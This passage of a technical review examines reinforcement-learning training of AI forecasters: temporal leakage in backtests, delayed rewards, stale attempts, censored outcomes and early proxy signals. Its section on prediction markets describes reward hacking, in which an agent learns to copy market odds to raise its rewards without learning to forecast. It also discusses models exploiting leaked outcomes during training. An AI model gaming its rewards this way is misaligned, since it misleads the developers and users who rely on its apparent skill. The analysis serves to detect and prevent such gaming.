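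Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order when they tested on questions from July 2025, after all the training events. This is good evidence that the order mattered little for the finished model, but it doesn't show whether the model exploited earlier answers during training, because by the end both versions had learned from the same events. Rising rewards during training are therefore not proof of better forecasting, and a developer needs a test set that begins after the last training question resolves, like the one Turtel and colleagues built.

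### Measuring the inflation

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that its training data included the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that models can fail this check without leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's knowledge cutoff, so the answers could not have been in its training data. They split each model's questions by date into two halves and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's in each half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061.

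The likely reason is that a model's training data is a legitimately better guide to the weeks just after it ends than to the following year. Data that ends in January covers who is in office, which bills are pending and which companies are in trouble. Most of that still holds in February, but much of it is out of date by October. Zhang and Stadie call this *recency*. Recency and memorised answers both raise a model's scores on earlier events, so a difference in scores isn't enough to tell them apart.

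Testing a model on more questions doesn't reveal how much leakage improved its score. If a model averages 0.15 on events before its knowledge cutoff, its score without leakage could be 0.15 if nothing leaked, or 0.25 if a good deal did. Zhang and Stadie prove that the forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with any leakage-free score from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible. Equal scores on events before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

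They also derive a formula for how much leakage improves the score on one question. Let *b*₀ be the Brier score of the forecast the model would have made honestly, and suppose that leaked information moves that forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original error, so the new Brier score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The improvement is the difference:

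*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*)

An honest forecast of 50% has a *b*₀ of 0.25. If the event happens and the model uses half of the leaked signal, *w* is 0.5 and the forecast rises to 75%. The Brier score falls to 0.0625, an improvement of 0.25 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.1875. Full knowledge of the answer would have improved the score by 0.25, so using half the signal gives 75% of the full improvement, and using 30% gives 51%.

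The formula also shows where to look for leakage. The same half-strength leak has very different effects depending on how surprising the event was:

| Honest forecast for an event that happens | Forecast after a half-strength leak | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.0075 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.6075 |

In training, then, the questions that reward leaked knowledge most are the ones where good judgement would have failed.

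The formula assumes that leaks always push a forecast towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie tested it by deliberately leaking answers. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. A single report per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is close to the lead of Turtel and colleagues' best model over o1. Sixteen reports improved it by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. The formula predicted the effect well for most questions but overestimated it for the hardest fifth.

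To find leakage that nobody planted, they use two methods, each of which needs something besides the scores:

- The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the knowledge cutoff. Recency should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly, so a jump suggests leakage. The researcher has to know the date accurately.
- The second compares the model with another one that can't have seen the answers. Suppose the first model's Brier score is 0.06 worse on later events than on earlier ones, and the clean model's is 0.04 worse. The shared 0.04 reflects harder questions and staler knowledge, which leaves 0.02 as the estimate of leakage.

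The second method works only if both models' forecasts would deteriorate at the same rate without leaked knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured an apparent leakage of 0.055. With GPT-5, a closer match, they found no significant leakage. The jump method can overstate leakage. In the experiment with planted reports, it gave 0.052, about twice the true average improvement of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the model had also learned to lean towards No, which made its later forecasts worse and the jump bigger.

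Zhang and Stadie mostly found no significant leakage in leading models. Five models that showed signs of leakage on the simple before-and-after check showed no significant leakage when compared with GPT-5. The jump method showed no significant jump in four models when other companies' models were used for comparison. It did show a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 knowledge cutoff when the comparison was with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the events, but that estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Compared with the other companies' models, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.034 and not significant, though those models' knowledge cutoffs are only a month later, so their training data may contain many of the same answers.

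To check the method, Zhang and Stadie applied it to programming problems that two older models are known to have partly memorised. They found a jump at each model's knowledge cutoff and nowhere else, so the method can detect leakage when there is enough of it. For the forecasting questions, the smallest effects it could reliably detect were between about 0.05 and 0.11. Many improvements that developers report from training are smaller than that, so a negative result can't rule out leakage large enough to matter.

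### What the defences cost

A frozen collection of articles is the most direct protection against misdated search results, because a copy saved before the cutoff can't include later edits. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 88 days of news for AI forecasters, uses 7.36 million stored articles and blocks all other access to the web.

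The main drawback is missing evidence. Major agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press don't allow Common Crawl to copy their articles. Because of the one-month gap, Chandak and colleagues' model also never practised with news from the last weeks before an event, which is often the most useful. Knowledge of the outcome can still leak through frozen pages if a modern search engine ranks them. FutureSearch's BTF-2 benchmark stores its pages but orders them by Google's current results, which its developers acknowledge is a possible leak.

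In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to recover some of the missing evidence. They combined live web search with an archive of about 20 million news pages, ranked only by statistics from before the cutoff. A language model checked each live page for information from after the cutoff before the forecaster could read it. This model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't remove a page just because the page's prediction turned out to be right. All eight models they tested forecast better with both sources than with neither, so clean search results can be useful.

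This screening takes a model call for almost every page, and it withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, some of them probably harmless. When Wang and colleagues had the checker re-examine 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that had passed the first time. At that rate, a forecaster that reads 20 live pages has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing at least one page with later information, though most such pages may not reveal the answer.

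A developer describes a similar training set-up in the blog post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*. The model gets tools that look like ordinary web tools but return old Wikipedia versions, archived pages and dated news. The developer reports that training with these tools worked far better than training on fixed summaries, and that the same model did better still with live tools. The post gives no figures for the comparison with live tools, but the result suggests that even a good imitation of the old web lacks useful information.

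Drawing questions only from some months after a model's stated knowledge cutoff guards against the answers already being in its weights, and drawing them only from after its release is safer still. Claude Sonnet 4 had a cutoff of January 2025 and was released in May 2025, so the stricter rule excludes four months of questions. The shortage of safe questions gets worse as companies release models more often and train them on more recent text. The newest model, which a developer would most like to improve, has the fewest safe questions, and a question set stops being safe once developers switch to models trained on later text. Wang and colleagues' system can generate a new set for any date its news archive covers, but only after enough events have resolved.

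Paleka and colleagues propose preventing logical leakage by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now. When a question has a fixed deadline, the developer only has to check that the deadline has passed. But this rule excludes every question with a later deadline, even if the event has already happened. In a set assembled in 2026, any question about the next ten years must date from 2016 or earlier, long before the knowledge cutoff of any current model. The rule therefore leaves mostly short-horizon questions for training.

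The most thorough defence is to train a language model from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. A developer could then draw training questions from decades of history. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, although with 1.3 billion weights they are tiny by current standards. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series that starts in 1999 and acknowledges that the date limits make its models weaker than ordinary ones.

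Larger models reduce this weakness. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They conclude that excluding later information reduces performance very little, but their own results are less favourable. Their model trained on text up to 2024 averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size. A 2024 cutoff excludes little text, so most of that gap probably comes from smaller budgets and different training methods rather than the cutoff. Closing the gap would require paying for nearly a full modern training run for every cutoff date.

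Later knowledge can leak even into these models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-weight model trained on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into the model. Such leaks can come from wrongly dated documents or old books with new introductions. Modern influence also entered later, when the team used Claude models to judge and improve the model's answers. After that stage, an earlier version of the model wrote in listicles.

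A model that knew none of the outcomes when training began would still learn outcomes from its rewards. None of these defences prevents that, and a developer who wants to replay fifty years of history would have to deal with it at every step.

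## Training loops that wait for the real outcome

Training on events that have not happened yet avoids the leaks that affect backtests, but the reward arrives late. Ordinary reinforcement learning software is designed to receive a score soon after each attempt. A developer who trains on live events has to save every attempt and wait for the outcome before scoring it.

### One day in FutureWorld

FutureWorld, a training system from April 2026, runs this cycle once a day. It gathers upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that nobody could settle objectively, have little practical value, or touch on sensitive subjects. About 2,000 remain for a typical business day. The system then groups similar questions within each subject and draws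 one from each group, which leaves 500 questions with a more even mix of subjects.

At 20:00 the model in training gets the 500 questions. It must run at least one Google search before answering, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. For each of the 2,000 attempts, the software saves the question, the searches and their results, and the final probability.

The next evening, while a new batch of 500 questions goes out, the software looks up the outcomes of the first batch. Each saved attempt gets a reward equal to the negative of its Brier score. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward. GRPO then compares the rewards of the four attempts at each question and updates the model's weights.

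The developers trained three models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, for eight days on two A100 chips. They saved a copy of each model every day, then tested all the copies on the same new questions so that easier questions on some days could not be mistaken for improvement. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration error generally improved with each day's copy. In a separate four-day run with the smallest model, more questions per day generally gave better results.

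These tests compare the copies with one another, not with a constant forecast, so it's hard to say how much the models learned about forecasting. The range in a question like the Dallas one is so narrow that the answer is usually No, and a small model can improve a good deal just by learning that. The test also covers only one day's questions.

The better calibration is a little surprising, because FutureWorld normalises rewards within each group. In standard GRPO, this includes dividing by the standard deviation, which pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. Perhaps eight days were too few for this effect to show.

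### Outcomes that miss the deadline

Over five days, the software could not find an outcome for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled check. FutureWorld discards these questions. Checking one evening later would have found about 78 of the 178 outcomes missing from a typical batch, lowering the share of questions without an outcome to 20%.

The discarded questions differ in subject from the rest. A football result appears within minutes, but government statistics can lag behind the event by a day or more. Suppose 160 questions in a batch of 500 concern official statistics, and 80% of their answers are late, compared with 15% of the answers to the other 340. The check would miss 179 outcomes, or about 36%, which is close to FutureWorld's actual rate. Official statistics would make up 32% of the questions the model answered but only 10% of those it learns from. FutureWorld balances the subjects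 before it sends the questions out, but discarding questions with late answers can undo much of that balancing.

Postponed events can also skew the answers towards Yes. If a company delays a product launch, the correct answer is No, but a program that finds no result on the company's website may drop the question. Backtests have the same bias when nobody reports that an event didn't happen.

FutureWorld could keep unresolved attempts until the answers appear, and it lists longer delays as a problem for future work. But an attempt also becomes less useful the longer it is kept.

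### Why stored attempts go stale

GRPO adjusts the probability of the words in each attempt, and these adjustments are most informative when the current model wrote the attempt. After a day of updates, the model may no longer reason as it did when it made the stored attempts. Training on them would then give feedback on its old ways of reasoning rather than the ones it uses now.

The standard correction weights each stored passage by the probability the current model gives it, divided by the probability the earlier version gave it when writing it. If training has halved the probability of a passage, the passage counts half as much. GRPO also limits how far this ratio can push an update, because a few passages with very large ratios could otherwise dominate. The correction works well while the two versions are similar, but when they differ a lot, the limit discards much of the signal.

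FutureWorld's stored attempts are only about a day old, but by the last batch of an evening's training, the model has already been updated many times since it made them. About 320 questions remain after the discards, with nearly 1,300 attempts in total, and the software processes them in batches of 32. The weights change about ten times in an evening if a batch means 32 questions, or about forty times if it means 32 attempts.

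Evidence on how much this matters comes from training on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where developers save computing time by having models generate attempts while their weights are being updated. *GAC* (2026) tested attempts that were 16 training steps old. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, existing methods for handling old attempts ended 4 to 5 percentage points below the 53.8% accuracy of training on fresh ones, while a new correction reached 53.7%. At 32 steps, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but the corrected version stayed stable.

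Shorter delays do not seem to make a model's attempts worse. In *DORA* (2026), a training system that allows a delay of at most three steps, attempts from the current model passed 58.9% of the time and attempts one step old passed 55.6%, but the pass rates matched on problems of equal difficulty. The gap arose because hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. This comparison covers only the quality of the old attempts. The experiments in *GAC* also measure how training on them affects the model, which is the greater concern for a forecasting loop.

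*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay while a model writes an attempt from the delay while the finished attempt waits in storage. When software can check answers immediately, a developer can shorten the second delay by pausing generation until training catches up. In a forecasting loop, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the event, which the developer can't speed up. The developer can either update the weights less often, which slows learning, or find a way to make new attempts after the outcome is known.

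### Saving the evidence before the answer appears

Chen and colleagues chose new attempts for EvoForesight, their October 2026 system. Many of its questions come from public calendars. New attempts normally require new searches, but once a match is over, a search returns the score, and the model gets rewarded for reading it.

EvoForesight therefore splits the work between two groups of language-model agents. While a question is still open, the *search team* plans the research, gathers evidence and checks its quality. The software saves everything the team finds. The *predict team* makes the forecast from the saved material and cannot search the web. After the event, the predict team can attempt the same question repeatedly. It uses its current weights each time, so the predictions don't go stale, and it sees only the evidence available before the outcome, so later web pages are kept out.

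The drawback is that outcomes never train the search team's weights, though this may matter little. Ye and colleagues' forecaster did its own searching, and most of its improvement still came from using the evidence better.

Repeating questions brings back the risk that the model memorises outcomes from its rewards, which Turtel and colleagues reduced by using each question only once. The frozen evidence is a better reason to believe the training signal was clean than the steady gains Chen and colleagues cite. They argue that a leaked answer would have made the rewards uniform and stopped the learning, but this is true only if the leak helps every attempt. If it helps only some, the rewards still differ and the model can still learn from them.

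### What EvoForesight changes after each round

EvoForesight turns its stored attempts into new weights, written advice and harder questions.

Chen and colleagues update the predict team's weights with GRPO and, in separate experiments, by fine-tuning the model on its successful attempts. Both methods count an attempt as successful if the outcome the model considered most likely occurred. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 51% therefore gets the same reward as one that assigns it 99%. This reward is not a proper scoring rule, and it gives the model no direct incentive to state honest probabilities. GRPO raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of the two models they tested.

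The written advice consists of *skills*, short texts that the agents look up while they work. Each skill has four levels, from a general principle of forecasting down to the exact procedure that worked on one question. An agent uses the most specific level that fits the new question. Creating skills requires no weight updates, but analyzing each attempt takes about 300,000 tokens.

The outcome plays no direct part in writing the skills. A judge model grades how well the search team worked, and another step extracts lessons from those grades. Chen and colleagues deliberately withhold the outcome from the judge because a good forecast can turn out wrong. This protects the skills from luck, but it makes them depend on a model's judgment of good research, which is the kind of grade that training on outcomes was supposed to replace.

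To make harder questions, the system calculates its error rate for each question category and writes instructions for producing more of the kinds it gets wrong. Given news about a women's 77 kg weightlifting final, the original question generator produced a question about who would win. With the new instructions, it produced one about the winner's total in kilograms. The same forecaster's accuracy fell from 60% on the original questions to 53% on the new ones.

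A category may have a high error rate only because its outcomes are close to random, and training can't fix that. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the forecaster was still more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was almost as large as before, so the new questions were probably not just random. Fine-tuning on them lowered the Brier score by a further 1.6% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

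The table gives the Brier scores by round. The weights are those of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, fine-tuned on its successful attempts.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated weights | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.630 | – |
| Written skills | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.122 |

The two rows come from different question sets, so the much lower scores in the second row aren't evidence that skills work better than new weights. The number of training examples for the weights grew from 600 to 1,000 between the rounds. The skills came from 88, then 186, then 262 attempts, with each set including the previous one.

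These are small improvements. Chen and colleagues sum the errors over all possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question their scores are twice the usual ones. The second round of weight training improved the score by 0.006, or about 0.003 on the usual scale. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, three runs identical except for the random seed differed in score by more than that.

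### The FutureX ranking

The most prominent result comes from *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an external live benchmark on which agents predict events that have not happened yet, with a leaderboard that changes weekly. EvoForesight's forecaster, running on the open model GLM-5.1, ranked first in three of the four weeks that Chen and colleagues report. They describe rating improvements of up to 195%.

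That percentage compares the forecaster's rating of 1.15 in the week of 17 August with the runner-up's 0.39. The average scores were much closer, at 53.59 and 51.71. The leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry ratings, which estimate how often one competitor beats another, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the usual formula, a difference of 0.76 means the leader wins about 68% of comparisons with the runner-up. Ratings of 0.80 and 0.04 would give the same win rate, but the same percentage calculation would show an improvement of 1,900%.

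It's also unclear how much learning from outcomes contributed to the ranking. The abstract attributes the ranking to a "self-improved forecaster", but the main text describes the leaderboard result as the "already-leading base form" that later rounds improve. If the main text is right, the ranking is evidence that separating searching from predicting helps, but not that the training loop does.

Chen and colleagues also published forecasts for the 2026 Nobel Prizes before the announcements. For physics, their forecaster was the only one of ten to list the winner, Francis Halzen, but it did so in only one of three runs and gave him a 1% chance. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that named nobody would have scored 1. Theirs scored 1.130, and none of the other nine scored below 1.

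### Whether the loop is recursive

Chen and colleagues call their method recursive self-improvement. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that learns from its failures how to improve the machinery that builds models, so that every later model benefits. EvoForesight does part of this, because its failures change the questions, which then change the next version of the model. But people designed the training method and the procedure for writing skills, and both stay the same from round to round.

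Two rounds of weight training and three rounds of skills are also too few to show that improvement is self-reinforcing, especially since each gain was smaller than the last. Chen and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the later skills covering rarer subjects, which their test seldom includes. The number of subject areas covered did grow from 168 to 479, so this could explain the slowdown, but confirming it would require a test on those rarer subjects.

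More data alone could explain the gains, without recursion, because each round used more attempts than the last. A direct test would compare 262 attempts from the original agent with 262 attempts from successively improved versions. If the attempts from the improved versions helped the system more, that would be evidence of compounding. Chen and colleagues list weight updates that compound from round to round as a goal for future work.

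EvoForesight also relies on Codex, OpenAI's agent, to draft many of the questions and to resolve the outcomes. Its forecaster could not keep the loop running alone, and any mistakes Codex makes about outcomes enter the training. Tan and colleagues set a stricter standard for their own system, in which the model being improved plays every role that needs a model.

Still, there is a good case for building a training loop on forecasts. A model that trains on its own judgements can reinforce its errors, because the same error affects both the answer and the grade. An election result doesn't depend on the model's answer. Each day's events also provide questions the model has never seen. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems rely on targets a machine can check, such as software tests and answer keys. Forecasting extends that kind of checking to questions that nobody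 can answer when the model attempts them.

This case is strongest for the updated weights, since the skills come from a judge that has no access to the outcome. But even for the weights, the system identifies weaknesses by counting only wrong answers, so it misses overconfidence, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that assigns 99% when it should assign 70% has the same error rate as a calibrated one. Ranking the categories by Brier score would expose this overconfidence.

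There are always new events to predict, but the training loop can't make them happen faster. A round can't finish until the outcomes of its events are known, so both FutureWorld and EvoForesight favour questions that resolve within about a day.

### Copying the market's odds

The answer to a live question can't leak because it doesn't exist yet, but a search may still find someone else's forecast. Prediction markets such as Polymarket, for example, publish prices that imply probabilities. If a share that pays a dollar if an event happens sells for 70 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 70%.

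An agent that learns to look up the market price can earn higher rewards without learning to forecast. In Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket study, copying the market price would have improved the Brier score more than twice as much as training did. If the agent happens to find and repeat the price in one of its four attempts at a question, that attempt will usually score best, and GRPO will make such searches more common.

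Someone who only wants a good forecast may not mind if a model copies the market price. But a model that learned to copy can't do so on questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time. Test scores can hide this weakness. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) examines an earlier benchmark in which the best language-model forecaster was given the market price and scored 0.109. The price alone scored 0.096, so the forecaster would have done better by repeating the price it was given.

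However, a system with access to market prices can still add its own judgement. The AIA system scored 0.075 on the same questions when it had the price, so it must have added information that the market lacked. To test the system's own forecasting ability, its developers blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. This only partly keeps the odds from the system, because news articles often quote them and bookmakers publish their own.

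*Foresight Arena* (2026) measures skill by scoring each forecast against the market price at the deadline, so an agent that copies the price earns no credit. This works well as a test, but it would not discourage copying as a reward in GRPO. All attempts at a question face the same market price, so subtracting the price's score lowers every reward by the same amount, which cancels out because GRPO compares attempts only with one another. To discourage copying, a developer has to keep the price out of the evidence or penalise the agent for using it.

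Some developers deliberately train models to match market prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes experiments that grade predictions against the market price instead of the actual outcome, treating the price as the best available estimate of the true probability. This removes the wait and most of the luck, since an accurate price immediately gives a probability that would otherwise take hundreds of outcomes to estimate. But the model also learns the market's mistakes, and its reward falls whenever it disagrees with the market, even if it is right.

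### Learning from outcomes without changing the weights

Other systems also keep a model's weights fixed and store lessons as text, as EvoForesight does with its skills. Most of them use outcomes more directly to choose which lessons to keep.

In *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent forecasts each question twice, once with advice from past cases and once without. When the outcome is known, the software compares the two scores. Cases whose advice helped gain weight and come up more often in later memory searches, while those whose advice hurt lose weight and gradually disappear.

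Over ten weeks and 500 questions from Prophet Arena, a live forecasting benchmark, the memory improved the Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini from 0.19 to 0.14. The version without memory used the same model and search tools, so the comparison is fair. The other three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, each improved by only 3% to 5%, so the large gain may be partly specific to GPT-4.1-mini.

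The system writes new lessons from its worst forecasts, then tries each lesson on the question that produced it and keeps those that improve the score. The outcome is known by then, so a lesson that merely hints at the answer would pass this test but fail when the agent later applied it to a different question. The weights should eventually filter out such lessons, though each one can worsen some forecasts first.

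*ForeDreamer* (2026) also stores procedures for handling evidence, including small programs that extract the useful parts of search results. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash, it scored 0.147 on Prophet Arena, where lower is better, compared with 0.206 when the same model read the full search results. The score was 0.177 without updates to the written lessons and 0.166 without updates to the procedures, so both kinds of update contributed.

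*ForecastCompass* (2026) stores general factors that helped predict past events, along with rules for adjusting probabilities. It revises both by comparing the original reasoning with a second analysis made after the question resolved. The stored factors and rules also helped in later periods and with other models. Working with other models is an advantage over trained weights, which a developer can't simply move to a newer model.

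The same approach works for numerical forecasts. The agent in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) chooses among several forecasting programs. Once the true value arrives, it can grade all the candidate forecasts, including those it didn't choose, and update its ranking of the programs. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the travel company Trip.com that adjusts forecasts of airline ticket sales for holidays and other events. When the actual sales come in, the agent records whether each adjustment helped and how large it should have been, and it consults those notes before the next holiday.

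Text lessons don't go stale the way stored attempts do, because using them doesn't depend on the probability of their exact words. A person can also read them and delete a bad one. But they can become outdated when the world changes. A note about how far ticket sales fall during the Spring Festival may mislead the agent after a new railway opens on the same route. Chen and colleagues say their library still needs ways to detect such failures and remove old advice.

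## Outcomes that take months or years

A training loop built on one-day questions can run 365 successive rounds in a year, each starting from the model that the previous round improved. With 90-day questions it can run four. Asking more questions at once doesn't raise that number. A developer who asks 500 ninety-day questions every day will receive about 500 outcomes a day after the first three months, but each one grades a forecast by the model as it was three months earlier. If the developer changes the training method, they have to wait three months to find out whether the change helped.

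Backtests avoid only part of the delay. The safest questions date from after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a model whose training data ends in January 2026 will have no safe two-year question with a known answer until January 2028, when it will probably be obsolete. Paleka and colleagues warn that success on the remaining short-horizon questions may not carry over to longer ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues add in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that these questions all come from one brief period. A model that practises on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a downturn.

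Questions that resolve quickly also tend to cover different subjects from those that resolve slowly. A training set chosen for speed has plenty of questions about weather, sport and share prices, but few about whether a new law reduces poverty or a drug prevents strokes. Even among questions with the same time limit, the first answers are not typical of the rest.

### Questions that are still open

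Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 5% chance per month of being taken over. A model must forecast whether each will be taken over within 12 months. Each company has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of avoiding a takeover all year, so the right forecast is 46%. After three months, buyers have taken over about 143 companies, and the other 857 questions are still open. As with the earlier questions about events before 2036, all the resolved questions have the answer Yes, so a model trained only on them learns to answer 100%. If a developer instead counts the open questions as No, the model learns to answer 14%.

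Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when the observation period ends before the outcome is known. They usually handle this with *survival analysis*, which was developed to study deaths and machine failures. It estimates the *hazard*, the rate at which an event happens among cases where it hasn't happened yet. In the example, 1,000 companies were at risk in the first month, 950 in the second and about 902 in the third, for a total of 2,852 company-months. The hazard is 143 takeovers divided by 2,852, or 5% a month. At that rate, a company has a 46% chance of being taken over within 12 months.

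The hazard also gives each open question a provisional label. A company that has gone three months without a takeover has a 37% chance of one in the remaining nine. If the 143 resolved cases are labeled 1 and the 857 open ones 0.37, the average label is 0.46, which is the correct one-year takeover rate.

This works only if the hazard stays the same in the unobserved months. The right forecast would be 22% if the hazard fell to 1% after the third month, and 67% if it rose to 10%, but the first three months of data would look the same in both cases. Many hazards do change. Legislatures, for example, often pass budgets just before the deadline. Older questions that have run for the full year would reveal such a pattern, which is useful for new forecasts only if it still holds.

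Online advertisers routinely face censoring because a customer may click on an advertisement and buy the product weeks later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a standard dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of purchases came within a day of the click and the rest were spread over a long period. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) combines a model of whether a customer will ever buy with a model of how long buyers take. A missing purchase counts as a No if much more time has passed than a buyer would normally need, but has little or no influence on training if it is too early to tell.

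Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, give the calculation for an open case. Let *c* be the chance that this customer would ever buy, and *s* the share of buyers who take longer than the time that has already passed. The chance that the purchase is still to come is

*cs* / (*cs* + 1 − *c*)

If *c* is 20%, the chance is 11% by the time half of all buyers would have bought, and 1.2% by the time 95% would have. Training alternates between estimating these chances and refitting the two models to them.

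Chapelle assumed that buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays often follow a periodic pattern and differ between customers and products. They let the data determine the shape of the hazard and predicted purchases better on a real dataset.

The same correction would suit forecasting questions about takeovers or loan defaults, where there are thousands of comparable cases. It would let a system like FutureWorld learn something from the questions it now discards. It is much less useful for questions about a peace treaty, because there are too few similar wars to estimate the hazard.

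### Early signs of the final outcome

Another way to shorten the wait is to train on an earlier event that usually accompanies the outcome. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting whether customers will finish an ebook. Finishing can take weeks, but after 24 hours the seller knows whether a customer has read a third of the book.

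The prediction then splits into a fast part and a slow part. Suppose 40% of a new book's readers get through a third of it in a day. Suppose also that, for earlier books, 70% of the readers who did this finished the book, and 10% of the others did. The forecast is that 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34% of the new book's readers will finish it. The seller can update the 40% every day, while the 70% and 10% come from older books whose outcomes are complete.

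This goes wrong if the new book has a gripping start and a dull second half, because people who read the first third quickly will give up more often than fast readers of earlier books did. Mann and colleagues therefore built a second version that holds up when the early sign is uninformative. On two real datasets, it beat both the simple split and a model that ignored the early sign.

Economists use a similar method to estimate the effects of policies. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many early results into a single prediction of the final one. They tested the method on a randomised trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside County, California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data from three other places to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted employment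 over nine years. When they applied this index to Riverside's first six quarters, the estimate was close to the programme's actual nine-year effect, with a 35% smaller standard error. Simply extending the early results would have overstated the benefit, because the programme's effects shrank over time.

The method needs a fair comparison between people who got the training and people who didn't, as well as two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means the programme affects the final outcome only through the early results. Smaller school classes would violate it if they raised adult earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure. *Comparability* means the early results predict the final outcome equally well in the old data and the new. Neither dataset contains both the programme and the final outcome, so the data can't show whether surrogacy holds. Athey and colleagues prove that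 if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any size of effect.

Training a forecaster on early signs also requires a version of surrogacy. Once the early sign is known, nothing the forecaster could see at the start should further help predict the outcome. The book with the dull second half breaks this condition if the forecaster could already see a review criticizing the ending.

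### When the early sign points the wrong way

Facebook once removed some quality rules, including those that push down clickbait, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts and other items appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active. A model trained on the one-month results would have learned that clickbait keeps people on the site.

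YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem. They thought that published work exaggerates reversals because they make interesting stories, and that reversals occur mainly with changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. But few platforms run many long experiments, so some reversals probably go unnoticed.

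An early sign can point the right way and still be too weak for good decisions. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. That figure overstates how well early results guide decisions, because most experiments show no clear benefit at either date and count as agreement. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that when the early index favoured a launch, the two-month result agreed 79% of the time, and that the index identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month result favoured. Even the two-month result is an early sign for a company that wants to keep its subscribers for years.

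Past data can exaggerate the value of an early sign when a hidden cause affects both the sign and the outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use a platform more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so raising this week's use by other means may do little for next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term use but reduces the number of users who stay. The problem matters when predicting the effects of a decision. It is less serious for a forecaster that only has to predict who will stay, because heavy use is still evidence that someone will.

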